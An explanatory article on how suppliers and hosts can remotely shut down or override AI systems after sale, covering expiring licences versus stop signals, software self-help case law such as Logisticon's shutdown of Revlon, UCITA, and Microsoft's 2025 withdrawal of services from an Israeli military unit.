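# Remote shutdown and override of AI systems after they are sold or licensed

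## What it means to switch off an AI system that someone else has bought

Remote shutdown of an AI system means stopping it, or stopping one customer's use of it, from somewhere other than where it is used. The supplier, the company that sold or licensed the system, often has this power. The host, the company whose computers run the system, may also have it, as may a government that can give orders to either. How hard a shutdown is depends mostly on whose machine holds the working copy.

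### Weights, and running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as these strengths, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly published models, says more loosely that the weights capture what the model has learned. The weights are stored as a file of numbers, which does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips, feeds in a question or an image, and lets the chips compute an answer. This is called inference, or running the model. Customers usually buy a system, which is one or more models plus other parts, such as a chat window and a content filter. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT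 is a system.

A developer (the party that trained the model) can let other people use it in two ways. Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a model's weights are both information and a tool, so the developer can either share the information or keep it and give people limited use of the tool. Someone who uses the model over the internet sends questions to a remote computer and gets answers back without ever receiving the weights, and the developer can end this access at any time. Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without asking anybody, unless the supplier has built in a need for permission. Shevlane notes that a developer who has shared information cannot later take it back.

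### Four forms of transfer

With hosted access, the customer gets only a login. The supplier keeps the weights on computers it controls and can cut off a customer by no longer answering its requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes how a supplier can limit the number of requests a customer may send, suspend that customer, retire one version of a model for everybody, or close the whole platform. Ansari checked the documentation of four large vendors (AWS, Amazon's cloud business; Anthropic; OpenAI; and Google) and found that each now offers some of these controls. Moving the computers closer to the customer changes little. British lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law-firm briefings, warned in 2026 that a technology company could still connect to a UK data centre and shut down a model hosted there.

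Switching off a model is more complicated when the copy runs on machines that the developer does not control. Sometimes a host controls them. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers other companies' models, runs the models in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and AWS documents that the models' providers have no access to those accounts. A developer who wants to cut off a Bedrock customer presumably has to go through AWS. In other cases the machines belong to the customer, such as a bank or a hospital. The supplier then has nothing of its own to switch off, so any control it keeps must be built into the copy or exercised over a network. The lawyers on Mondaq add that such a remote shutdown also relies on the customer not tampering with the device to block it.

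Some suppliers sell hardware, such as AI chips or robots, and the buyer takes possession of the whole object. A chip maker may not have supplied any model, so disabling a chip would stop whatever its owner was running on it. This is why there is a dispute over whether Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, should build in the power to disable them. A robot has motors as well as computers, and often carries its own copy of the model's weights because it may lose its connection as it moves around. Shevlane gives driverless cars as the example. Stopping a moving machine also has direct physical consequences, unlike stopping a chatbot, because a car could come to rest in a live traffic lane.

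The last form is open weights, where the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. Everyone who downloads it then has their own copy, and the developer has no list of them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do after release if it hosts the model (monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards, discontinue the model) and concludes that the developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. That paper argues for restricting the most capable open models, so readers might discount it a little. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself. They point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Even a repair reaches only the copies whose users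 choose to install it.

The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many users will reach them through a host. That host can cut off their access, but it cannot stop them from using the same model through another host.

### Override, local controls and bare prohibitions

Override means changing or taking over what a running system does without stopping it. A supplier overrides a hosted model when it tightens a filter to block the model's answers on some subject, or replaces the model with a different version. A remote operator who takes the controls of a robot also overrides it. Customers can find an override harder to notice than a shutdown, since the system still runs. Throttling, the first of Ansari's steps, falls between override and shutdown. The customer gets the same answers but fewer of them per minute, and a low enough limit has practically the same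 effect as a shutdown.

A stop control held by the customer differs from one held by the supplier. The customer can use the red button on a factory robot or the power switch on a hospital server without the supplier's help, but the supplier cannot use either to shut the machine down against the customer's wishes. With hosted access, only the supplier can shut down the model, though the customer can stop using it at any time.

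Finally, a supplier may have forbidden a use without any technical means of preventing it. Most AI contracts include a usage policy that sets out what the customer may not do with the system. A supplier that hosts the model can watch for breaches and suspend the customer. If the customer holds the copy and the supplier has built no controls into it, the supplier can enforce the policy only with a lawyer's letter and perhaps a lawsuit. It may not learn of the breach at all because, as Shevlane points out, it has no direct way to monitor software running on someone else's machine.

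### Stop signals and expiring licences

A supplier that wants a real hold on a copy in someone else's possession can choose between two basic designs.

One way to switch off a sold system is with a stop signal, where the system runs until it receives a message to stop. The difficulty is delivering that message. The machine's owner controls the network cable and the firewall and can block the message, and an accidental fault in the line has the same effect. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, observes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to hardware in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection.

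In the other design, the system runs only while it holds a valid permission, which lapses after a fixed time (or, in some proposals for chips, such as the one in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), after a fixed amount of computation). To stop a customer, the supplier declines to renew the permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call it the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because an owner can block any stop message but cannot produce a renewal. That seems right when the owner means to resist. This advantage has little bearing on hosted access, where the supplier controls the machine. It is also less important for a customer who would obey a recall notice anyway.

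Microsoft's Document Intelligence software uses AI models to read invoices, receipts and identity documents. Customers can run it on their own computers in containers, which are self-contained packages of software. For customers who need to work entirely offline, Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* describes a licence file that cannot be used to run the container after its expiration date. Microsoft says the licence also decrypts certain files in the container, so those files stay encrypted for a customer without one. Microsoft approves these customers individually and sells them the service by the calendar year.

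The ordinary connected version can run for much less time without a connection. Microsoft's *Install and run containers* states that the software reports its usage for billing every 10 to 15 minutes and stops serving requests if ten attempts to connect fail. A broken internet connection therefore stops software on the customer's own machine in roughly 100 to 150 minutes. The purpose is to secure payment, not safety, but the mechanism is the same.

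Shevlane judged that time-limited licence keys on local copies were likely to be less secure than control through the cloud, and a skilled and patient owner can attack the software that checks the licence. A stricter variant releases the decryption key only to hardware that can prove what software it is running, as with Google's Gemini model on customers' own servers.

### A hospital with a seven-day licence

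The drawback of an expiring licence is that the machine can't distinguish between a supplier that refuses to renew and one that can't be reached. Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own servers to flag urgent brain scans. The licence lasts seven days, and the software fetches a new one every night. One night, just after the renewal, a digger cuts the hospital's cable, and the repair takes ten days. The model works for the first seven days and then stops, leaving the radiologists without it for three days, although the hospital has paid its bills and nobody at the supplier decided to switch the model off. If the software renewed the licence only once a week and the cable were cut six days after a renewal, the model would be off for nine of the ten days.

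Now suppose the cable is fine and the supplier discovers that the model misses a certain kind of bleed. The supplier stops renewing the licence at once, but the hospital's copy may still run for up to seven more days. The length of the licence therefore sets both the longest outage the hospital can get through without losing the model and the longest the supplier may have to wait for a shutdown to take effect. A thirty-day licence would have kept the model running while the cable was cut, but it could also have left a faulty model reading scans for a month.

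With a stop signal, the hospital would have kept the model during the ten-day outage, but the supplier could not have stopped it in that time if it was faulty. If the supplier went bankrupt and its servers shut down, hospitals with a stop-signal system would keep the model indefinitely, while those on seven-day licences would lose it within a week.

Google sells hardware that sits on the customer's premises but is managed from Google's cloud. If the hardware loses its connection to Google, programs on it continue to run for up to seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*. Some of the system can fail sooner. By default, a machine that reboots during the outage cannot rejoin its group because it cannot refresh its authentication key, though customers can arrange a grace period in advance. The feature does protect against outages, and Google presents it that way, not as a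 shutdown tool. Still, a customer with a ten-day outage would have good reason to worry about what happens after the seventh day.

Some measures can soften the trade-off. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with backup routes for renewing them, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried in by hand. A hand-delivered renewal would have solved the hospital's problem. Petrie and colleagues also propose a "baseline ruleset", a minimum set of functions that keeps working after a licence lapses. Their proposal is for chips, but a hospital might negotiate something similar. They acknowledge that nobody can reliably force an owner to update the baseline, so a mistake in it may be permanent. A supplier can also combine the two designs, using a stop signal for speed and an expiring licence in case the signal never arrives.

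### Four questions to ask of any case

Switching off an AI system that someone else has bought raises four questions: who can stop it, by what mechanism, on what authority, and who answers for the harm of stopping it or of not stopping it. Each can involve a different party. The company whose name is on the product may have no way to switch it off, as with a developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock. The seller does not necessarily control licence renewal either. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that would be issued by one government or by a majority of several governments.

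A supplier may also have the technical means to cut a customer off without the authority to do so, or have the authority but lack the means. That authority might come from the contract, a court, or a statute or government order that requires the supplier to act.

Responsibility for harm tends to get the least attention until something goes wrong. The lawyers on Mondaq imagine an accountancy firm that relies on an AI agent to take on new clients. The firm might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. They then quote the standard terms of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which allow it to suspend service where the law prohibits it or where providing it would become materially more expensive. Under these terms, Anthropic "will have no liability" for the customer's resulting losses, so the customer bears them. The terms do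 not deal with the opposite harm. If the hospital's model misses a bleed on the fifth day after the supplier stopped renewing, the patient was never a party to the contract, and a clause about suspensions does not settle what the supplier or the hospital owes.

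## Logisticon's shutdown of Revlon's software, and the contract law since

Suppliers were switching off customers' software by telephone decades before anyone sold access to a large AI model. In October 1990 Logisticon, a small software company in Santa Clara, California, dialled into the computers of cosmetics maker Revlon and disabled the inventory software that ran two of its warehouses. Lawyers who draft AI contracts today face the same problem of deciding what a supplier may do to a customer without going to court, and who bears the loss.

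### Three days without a warehouse system

Logisticon had a $1.2 million contract to write software for Revlon's warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. According to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), Revlon complained that the software had never worked properly. On 9 October it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel, and would withhold further payments until Logisticon fixed the bugs. Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, called the bugs minimal, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report reposted in Fitzgerald's *Logisticon vs. Revlon* (1990). Gallagher also said that Revlon would not pay the last $180,000 unless it got free access to the source code, the human-readable text of the program, which would have let it copy software worth millions.

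Revlon had given Logisticon dial-up access, a telephone connection into the computer system, so that Logisticon could develop and test the software, as Gitter (1993) explains in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*. On the night of 15 October, Logisticon's staff used that connection to disable the software. They did not tell Revlon in advance, according to Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick*. A few hours later, Gallagher sent a fax offering to restore the system once the two companies agreed on payment.

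Both distribution centres stopped for three days, and hundreds of workers went home. Logisticon restored the software on 19 October. Gitter puts the delayed deliveries at $20 million, while Time gives Revlon's figure of up to $60 million in unshipped goods. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the unpaid bill, but Revlon presumably shipped most of those goods later, so its actual loss would have been smaller.

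Revlon sued on 22 October. It brought contract claims, accused Logisticon of misappropriating trade secrets, and described the shutdown as extortion. It also alleged that Logisticon had planted viruses in the program and activated them later, which would mean that the supplier had prepared the shutdown well in advance. Gallagher called the shutdown a repossession, denied destroying any data, and said that a small company had no other remedy. The two sides settled within months. The Los Angeles Times' *Revlon Settles Suit With Software House* (1991) gives no terms because the companies did not release them. No court ruled on whether Logisticon was entitled to shut down the software, so lawyers looking for a precedent have had to use less famous cases.

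### A supplier that won and a supplier that lost

Lawyers call this self-help, which means enforcing a right without going to court. American commercial law has long allowed it for physical goods. If a borrower defaults on a loan secured by a car, the lender can take the car without a court order, provided it does not "breach the peace" by, for example, using violence or breaking a lock. Gitter reports that courts have even forgiven some trickery, as with nineteenth-century creditors who posed as piano tuners to recover a piano. Gitter expected the ban on breaching the peace to do little to restrain software suppliers, since they can disable a program by telephone without meeting the customer.

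The supplier in the first case was ADP, a large computer-services company that sold systems to farm-equipment dealers. One dealer, Jack Farrell Implement, stopped paying its software licence fees. On 30 June 1987 ADP warned that it would end its services on 8 July unless Farrell paid, and on 8 July it deactivated the software. Farrell then paid. ADP said it promptly reactivated the software, but Farrell denied this. ADP also contended that Farrell afterwards disconnected its modem to keep ADP from getting in again, which would have prevented another remote shutdown.

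Farrell accused ADP of extortion, trespass, nuisance and unlawful access to its communications. In *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected all of these claims. The licence said that ADP kept ownership of the software and could cancel if the dealer defaulted, so the court treated the deactivation as an exercise of contract rights. It relied on the right to cancel and did not point to any clause about remote deactivation. The claim of unlawful access failed because Farrell's contract had given ADP access to the system. The court also considered it irrelevant whether ADP had turned the software back on.

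The same ruling also affects who pays for a shutdown. ADP's contract excluded consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a failure, such as sales missed while a system is down. Most of the harm from a shutdown is of this kind. The court upheld the exclusion because both sides were experienced businesses. Farrell could still claim that the system had not worked as promised, but could recover only the difference between what it was worth and what it should have been worth.

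In the second case, the customer won even though it owed the supplier money. Clayton X-Ray, which sold X-ray machines and film, bought a computer system from Professional Systems for $42,800 and never paid the last $10,000. The software was full of bugs. One of the supplier's employees spent 1,100 hours trying to fix and adapt it, and in 1985 the supplier was still working through a list of 119 bugs. The supplier's president then told an employee to visit Clayton, say that some programs needed changing, and secretly load a lock-up program. On 31 October 1986 the program locked Clayton out of its business records and displayed a message to call about its bill. Clayton regained access fairly quickly, but only because it found a former employee of the supplier who could undo the lock.

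A jury awarded Clayton $1,050 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages for conversion, which is the wrongful taking or control of someone else's property. It also awarded Clayton $60,000 because the system was defective. Professional Systems won the unpaid $10,000. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld all of this in *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991), and held that Professional Systems had no legal right, or even an arguable one, to lock the system. The conversion damages came to $11,050, nearly as much as the $11,628 account that Professional Systems had locked the system to collect.

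Both customers were behind on their payments and both said the product was bad. But ADP had a licence it could cancel and gave eight days' warning, whereas Professional Systems had sold its system outright and installed the lock by deceit. The piano tuners might have fared worse in Missouri, though *Clayton* is weaker authority than it appears, because the supplier offered no real argument against the conversion verdict and the appeal court examined only whether the evidence justified punitive damages.

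Other courts have disliked hidden devices. Gitter cites *Frank & Sons v. Information Solutions*, a 1988 federal case in Oklahoma in which the court issued an injunction against a supplier that had used an undisclosed "drop-dead device". The trade magazine Control Global describes a law firm whose customer-management software contained a time bomb, code that disables a program at a set moment. The firm had to buy an upgrade, and a court held that its allegations were enough to support a claim under the federal computer-fraud statute.

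Logisticon's case would have fallen somewhere between ADP and Professional Systems, and Revlon might well have won. Logisticon had permission to enter Revlon's computers, but only for development and testing, and it gave no warning of the shutdown. In a fax, Gallagher justified the shutdown as "the only leverage available", which is not how a supplier with a clear contract right would normally put it.

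### Section 816 and the two states that adopted it

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, was meant to replace these scattered rulings with one set of rules for software contracts. A national commission drafted it as a model act that each state could choose whether to pass. Section 816 dealt with "electronic self-help", in which a supplier cancels a licence and then uses electronic means to stop the customer from using the software. The section originally allowed this if the customer had specifically agreed to it and the supplier first gave 15 days' notice stating what the customer had done wrong. The commission amended the model act in 2000 to ban the practice in mass-market sales, and again in 2002 to ban it altogether.

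The amendments came too late to make much difference. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Amendments to the Uniform Computer Information Transaction Act* (2003) lists only Virginia and Maryland as having adopted the act. Several other states, including Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia, had passed "bomb shelter" laws to protect their residents from it. Self-help was one reason for the hostility, and an earlier note by Wiggin and Dana calls it a major point of contention in the drafting.

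Virginia and Maryland had both passed the act in 2000, but neither adopted the full ban. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* (2006) prohibits the practice in mass-market deals and in other deals requires the customer to consent separately to the term authorising it, so signing the contract as a whole is not enough. Section 22-816 of the Maryland Code also requires the supplier to give the customer a chance to fix the breach before cancelling the licence. Logisticon's shutdown of Revlon's software would almost certainly have been unlawful under either statute.

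Virginia's act treats expiring licences differently. Under another section of the Code of Virginia, a limit that operates automatically, regardless of any breach, does not count as electronic self-help. A one-year licence that stops after a year is therefore acceptable in principle. The seven-day licence on a hospital's scan-reading model is a harder case. If the supplier normally renews it every night and stops because of an unpaid bill, it could argue that it merely let the licence run out. The hospital could reply that the same section does not authorise automatic restraints to enforce remedies for breach. Both arguments seem plausible, and a supplier would be wise to get the separate consent anyway.

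### Why a hosted service is easier to cut off

All of these customers ran the software on their own machines. To stop it, a supplier had to get into those machines, electronically or with a disk, and most of the legal risk came from that entry. The supplier of a hosted model can shut off access without entering the customer's system or taking anything the customer owns. Without an entry, there is little for the computer-fraud statutes to apply to.

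Maryland's version of UCITA treats hosted and installed software differently. A contract for a hosted AI model fits the definition of an "access contract" in the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000), which covers electronic access to another person's information processing system. Under Section 22-814 of the Maryland Code, a supplier may discontinue access after a material breach, or whenever the agreement so provides, generally with only three days' notice. For an installed copy, the Maryland Code's *Right to possession and prevent use* (2013) lets a supplier act without going to court only if it can do so without a breach of the peace or a foreseeable risk of personal injury. That section exempts access contracts. Under this provision, a supplier would therefore have to consider the risk to patients before disabling a model on the hospital's own servers,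 but not before cutting off access to a model it hosted itself.

Hosting also changes who has to go to court. Professional Systems could have sued for its $10,000 while Clayton kept using the computer. With a hosted model, the supplier can suspend first, and the customer must then persuade a judge to intervene while its business is stopped.

### What a customer can argue in California

California has few published decisions on suspended cloud services, so a customer there must rely on older, more general doctrines. A lawyer who defends companies in software audits describes these doctrines in an article on Mondaq. The lawyer plainly favours customers and accuses some software publishers of deliberately inflating their claims, which makes the article's concessions to suppliers more convincing.

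Suppose an AI supplier says that a customer has used more than it paid for and owes $400,000. The customer pays $100,000 and disputes the rest. The supplier threatens to cut off the model on Friday.

If the contract allows suspension only after 30 days' notice and the supplier gives none, the customer has a simple claim for breach. If the contract lets the supplier suspend whenever it suspects overuse, the customer can invoke the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that the law reads into every contract. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that the covenant cannot prohibit what a contract expressly permits, but said that it has particular force where one side has discretion over the other's rights. The customer would need to show that the supplier was using its discretion as a pretext, for instance to collect money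 that it knew the customer did not owe.

The customer might pay the remaining $300,000 and argue later. The doctrine of economic duress can undo a payment or settlement if the other side acted wrongfully and left no reasonable alternative. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a California court refused to enforce a release of claims because one company had obtained it by withholding money it admitted owing, knowing that the other faced ruin. The Mondaq lawyer advises customers to state that they are paying under protest and to record why they had no choice. Knowingly making a false claim can count as wrongful. But if the customer has committed a serious breach and not fixed it, a threat to use a clear right to suspend service is not wrongful just because it harms the customer. A customer of an AI company may also struggle to show that it had no alternative if it could have moved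 to a rival's model in a few days.

A conversion claim is strongest when the supplier has blocked something that belongs to the customer, such as its records, its backups or a local installation, and much weaker when the customer has only a right to use the supplier's service. A company that has stored years of case files with an AI supplier might have a good claim to get them back, while one that only sends questions and receives answers has little property on which to base a claim. *Clayton X-Ray* is a useful analogy, but as a Missouri decision it does not bind a California court.

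Business customers can also argue that a contract is unconscionable, though this rarely works for a company that had lawyers and could have chosen another supplier. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, courts can grant injunctions and order the return of money, but they cannot award ordinary damages.

An injunction is probably the most useful remedy, because it can keep the model running during the dispute. The court weighs the customer's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and it can refuse. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an English case in which a company, Blade, asked the High Court to lift a supplier's remote lock. Blade held the data on its own server but could not read it without the supplier's software, and it said its business was suffering irreparable harm. The court refused an interim injunction because Blade had not shown that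 refusing it carried a sufficiently greater risk of injustice than granting it.

### Suspension clauses and what customers ask for

Since so much depends on wording, suppliers have good reason to write broad suspension clauses. Enterprise software contracts commonly list non-payment, security risks, overuse and breaches of the usage policy as grounds, and Microsoft relied on its usage terms when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. The Anthropic terms quoted earlier go beyond the customer's conduct to cover legal bans and rising costs. A period to fix a breach, like the eight days ADP gave Farrell to pay, would not help in those cases, because the customer has not breached the contract and cannot change the law.

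Anthropic's exclusion of liability is also wider than ADP's, which left Farrell with a claim for direct damages. Anthropic's covers any damage or loss that the customer may incur because of a suspension, including lost data. A customer's best argument is probably that the suspension fell outside the permitted grounds, in which case the exclusion might not apply. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a paper by British lawyers published by the industry group NEPIC, says that terms like these are normal. Most AI contracts do not guarantee constant service, and suppliers can usually suspend an unlawful service without liability.

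Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for something better:

- Compensation for suspensions, which the NEPIC article thinks possible in large outsourcing deals but difficult for cheap, standard services.
- Notice, time to fix a breach, and a neutral decision before the supplier cuts off access. The Mondaq lawyer treats short cure periods and suspension before any neutral review as signs of an unfair contract, so these are natural things to negotiate.
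- A right to export data, so that the customer can move to another supplier. This would also help if the supplier went bankrupt.
- For installed copies, a clause that either forbids electronic self-help or says exactly when the supplier may use it. Gitter was already recommending this in 1993.

If a customer has built an AI model into its own product, a suspension may also put it in breach of its promises to other people. The NEPIC article suggests that such companies put suspension rights and liability limits into their own contracts too, and avoid promising more reliable service than their AI supplier has promised them. It also recommends insurance. Some cyber policies pay for business interruption when a system fails without any attack.

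Some customers now want a shutdown right of their own. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says that companies are already asking AI vendors for the ability to intervene. A customer can always stop using a hosted model, but many companies get AI as part of a larger product, and Bhargava observes that they do not always know when the vendor has turned it on. If an accounting package includes an agent that starts paying the wrong invoices, the customer needs the vendor to supply a separate control so that it can stop the agent without abandoning the whole package.

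Bhargava recommends that customers also decide in advance when to slow such a system down, when to stop it entirely, and how to do so without crippling technology they have paid for. Contracts can divide liability for harm the system causes, though Bhargava warns that the cause of the harm will be hard to prove once a customer has adapted a vendor's model with its own data. Some states also reject the defence that the AI acted by itself. If a customer negotiates for a stop button and then fails to use it, the vendor is likely to raise this in court.

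## Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Newspapers had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, a use that Microsoft's terms of service prohibit. Microsoft hosted the services it supplied, so it could disable them without getting into the customer's machines the way Logisticon had with Revlon, but it was harder for Microsoft to find out what the customer was doing with the services.

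### What the press alleged

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call into Microsoft's work with Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Previously the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects. With Azure, the sources said, it began storing the calls of millions of people and aimed for "a million calls an hour".

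Three intelligence sources said the military had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer described it as the place to find an excuse for arresting someone in the West Bank when there was no good reason to.

The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of other army units also bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

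Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, which seems to conflict with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

### Two reviews

Microsoft had already reviewed its dealings with the Israeli military once, after complaints from employees and the public. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that this internal review, with extra fact-finding by an outside firm, had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli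 defense ministry does on other companies' clouds.

After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees what the review had found so far. He said that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers therefore worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. These supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

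Some later accounts overstate what Microsoft's second review found. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement to Microsoft's shareholders, asserts that the review found mass surveillance data on Azure, but Microsoft has not said that. Nobody on the review examined the contents of the data, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out. Microsoft acted on its billing records and correspondence, read alongside the press reports. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft does not disclose the ministry's reply.

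### Which services stopped and which continued

A host has four options: limit the rate of use, suspend one customer, retire a model version, or close the platform. Microsoft chose a narrow form of suspension. It disabled "specified" subscriptions, the accounts under which a customer orders and pays for services. The investors count at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military, so Microsoft could cut off one unit without affecting the others.

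The other steps would have suited this case poorly. A rate limit might have slowed the analysis of new calls but would have left the old recordings in place. Retiring a translation model would have taken it away from every Azure customer, and closing the platform would have stopped work at hospitals and banks worldwide.

Smith did not name the unit, the subscriptions or the AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and in June 2026 it was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including language translation. Because the ministry keeps hundreds of subscriptions, it could presumably try to move the same work to another subscription. Smith mentioned steps to ensure compliance with the terms but did not describe them.

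Controls of this kind are common. Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models. Fifteen of them rest on technology already in commercial production, though this shows only that the technology exists. Ansari judges the controls adequate against cooperative companies and users of low to medium capability, but none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys models itself. Microsoft could switch off Unit 8200's access because the unit was renting Azure, but the unit had the skill and money to go elsewhere.

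### The data left first

Smith's announcement came fifty days after the Guardian's article. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* (2025) relays the Guardian's finding that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of data, which was hastily moved out after the article appeared. The Guardian's sources thought the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this.

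*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected Microsoft to withdraw its services and had backed up its data before losing access. Moving 8,000 terabytes in fifty days takes a steady connection of about 15 gigabits per second, which a large data centre can easily provide. Ynet's *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reports that a senior officer, asked more than two months earlier whether the army was prepared for American companies to stop supplying it, had answered "Of course". Ynet still wrote that a full change of provider, with new software and retrained staff, could take months.

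It is uncertain how much the cut-off hurt the unit. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that it was not harming operations, but Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that intelligence analysis might become less efficient for a while, though analysts did not expect the unit's intelligence gathering to be paralysed. Israeli officials had reason to play down the damage, and outsiders cannot check their claims. Still, it seems unlikely that the unit lost its archive.

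Cutting off a hosted AI model has a different effect from cutting off storage. The model runs on Microsoft's servers, so the unit lost access as soon as Microsoft disabled the service and had to find a substitute. The stored recordings were the unit's own files, and a customer with any warning can copy its files elsewhere. Lawyers recommend notice periods and data export rights to honest customers, but these terms are just as useful to an abusive one. Microsoft could have blocked access on 6 August, which might have stopped the unit from moving the archive, but it would have been seizing a government's records on the basis of a newspaper article.

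### How a host learns of misuse

A cloud host such as Microsoft can see how much a customer stores, in which country, and which AI services it uses, but not whose voices are on the customer's recordings. A broadcaster that stores 8,000 terabytes of old programmes on Azure and subtitles them with speech recognition might have a bill much like that of an intelligence unit storing and transcribing phone calls. The host could tell the two apart by listening to the recordings, but few hospitals or banks would entrust their files to a company that opened them on suspicion. Ansari notes that the privacy problem is worse for running models than for training them, because monitoring each query exposes what individual users are doing.

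Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. That is true, but the evidence that persuaded Microsoft came from its own business records, and at least some of those must already have existed when the first review found nothing. Some Microsoft staff may also have known a good deal. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit was running out of server space and that the files were audio, adding that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

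IHRB, a human rights institute that is broadly complimentary about Microsoft's conduct, concludes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. The investors add that employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. In August 2025, Microsoft fired four employees who had joined protests on its premises, for what it called serious breaches of company policy. Whatever their merits, the dismissals can't have encouraged other employees to come forward.

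I would put the failure down to privacy only in part, then: the Guardian's main contribution was to tell Microsoft what to look for.

Most of Microsoft's follow-up measures of June 2026 address this gap. They include tighter review before it signs national security contracts, more guidance for employees, and an anonymous portal where employees can report concerns. Microsoft is also re-examining how it manages security clearances outside the United States, presumably because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may not be free to tell head office what the customer is doing. The investors complain that the measures have no deadlines. None of the measures would let Microsoft read a customer's files, so it will still depend on people to report problems.

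Cutting off a customer also ends the host's limited view of what that customer is doing. If the recordings are now on another company's cloud, Microsoft can no longer see them. Even so, Microsoft was in a better position than Anthropic would be with Claude on US military networks, where it could neither monitor the model's use nor stop it.

### What happened in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, lost his job over the affair. He left in May 2026, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, after global management investigated whether the Israeli office had been open about the ministry's use of Azure. Several managers in the office's governance department also left. The investigators had gone on to examine other military units, and Globes called the dispute over Unit 8200 "only the tip of the iceberg". Microsoft declined to comment on the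 report. It put the subsidiary under Microsoft France and in August hired a new head from Nvidia, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

Globes also reported estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft to provide mainly simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry and Microsoft both reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale.

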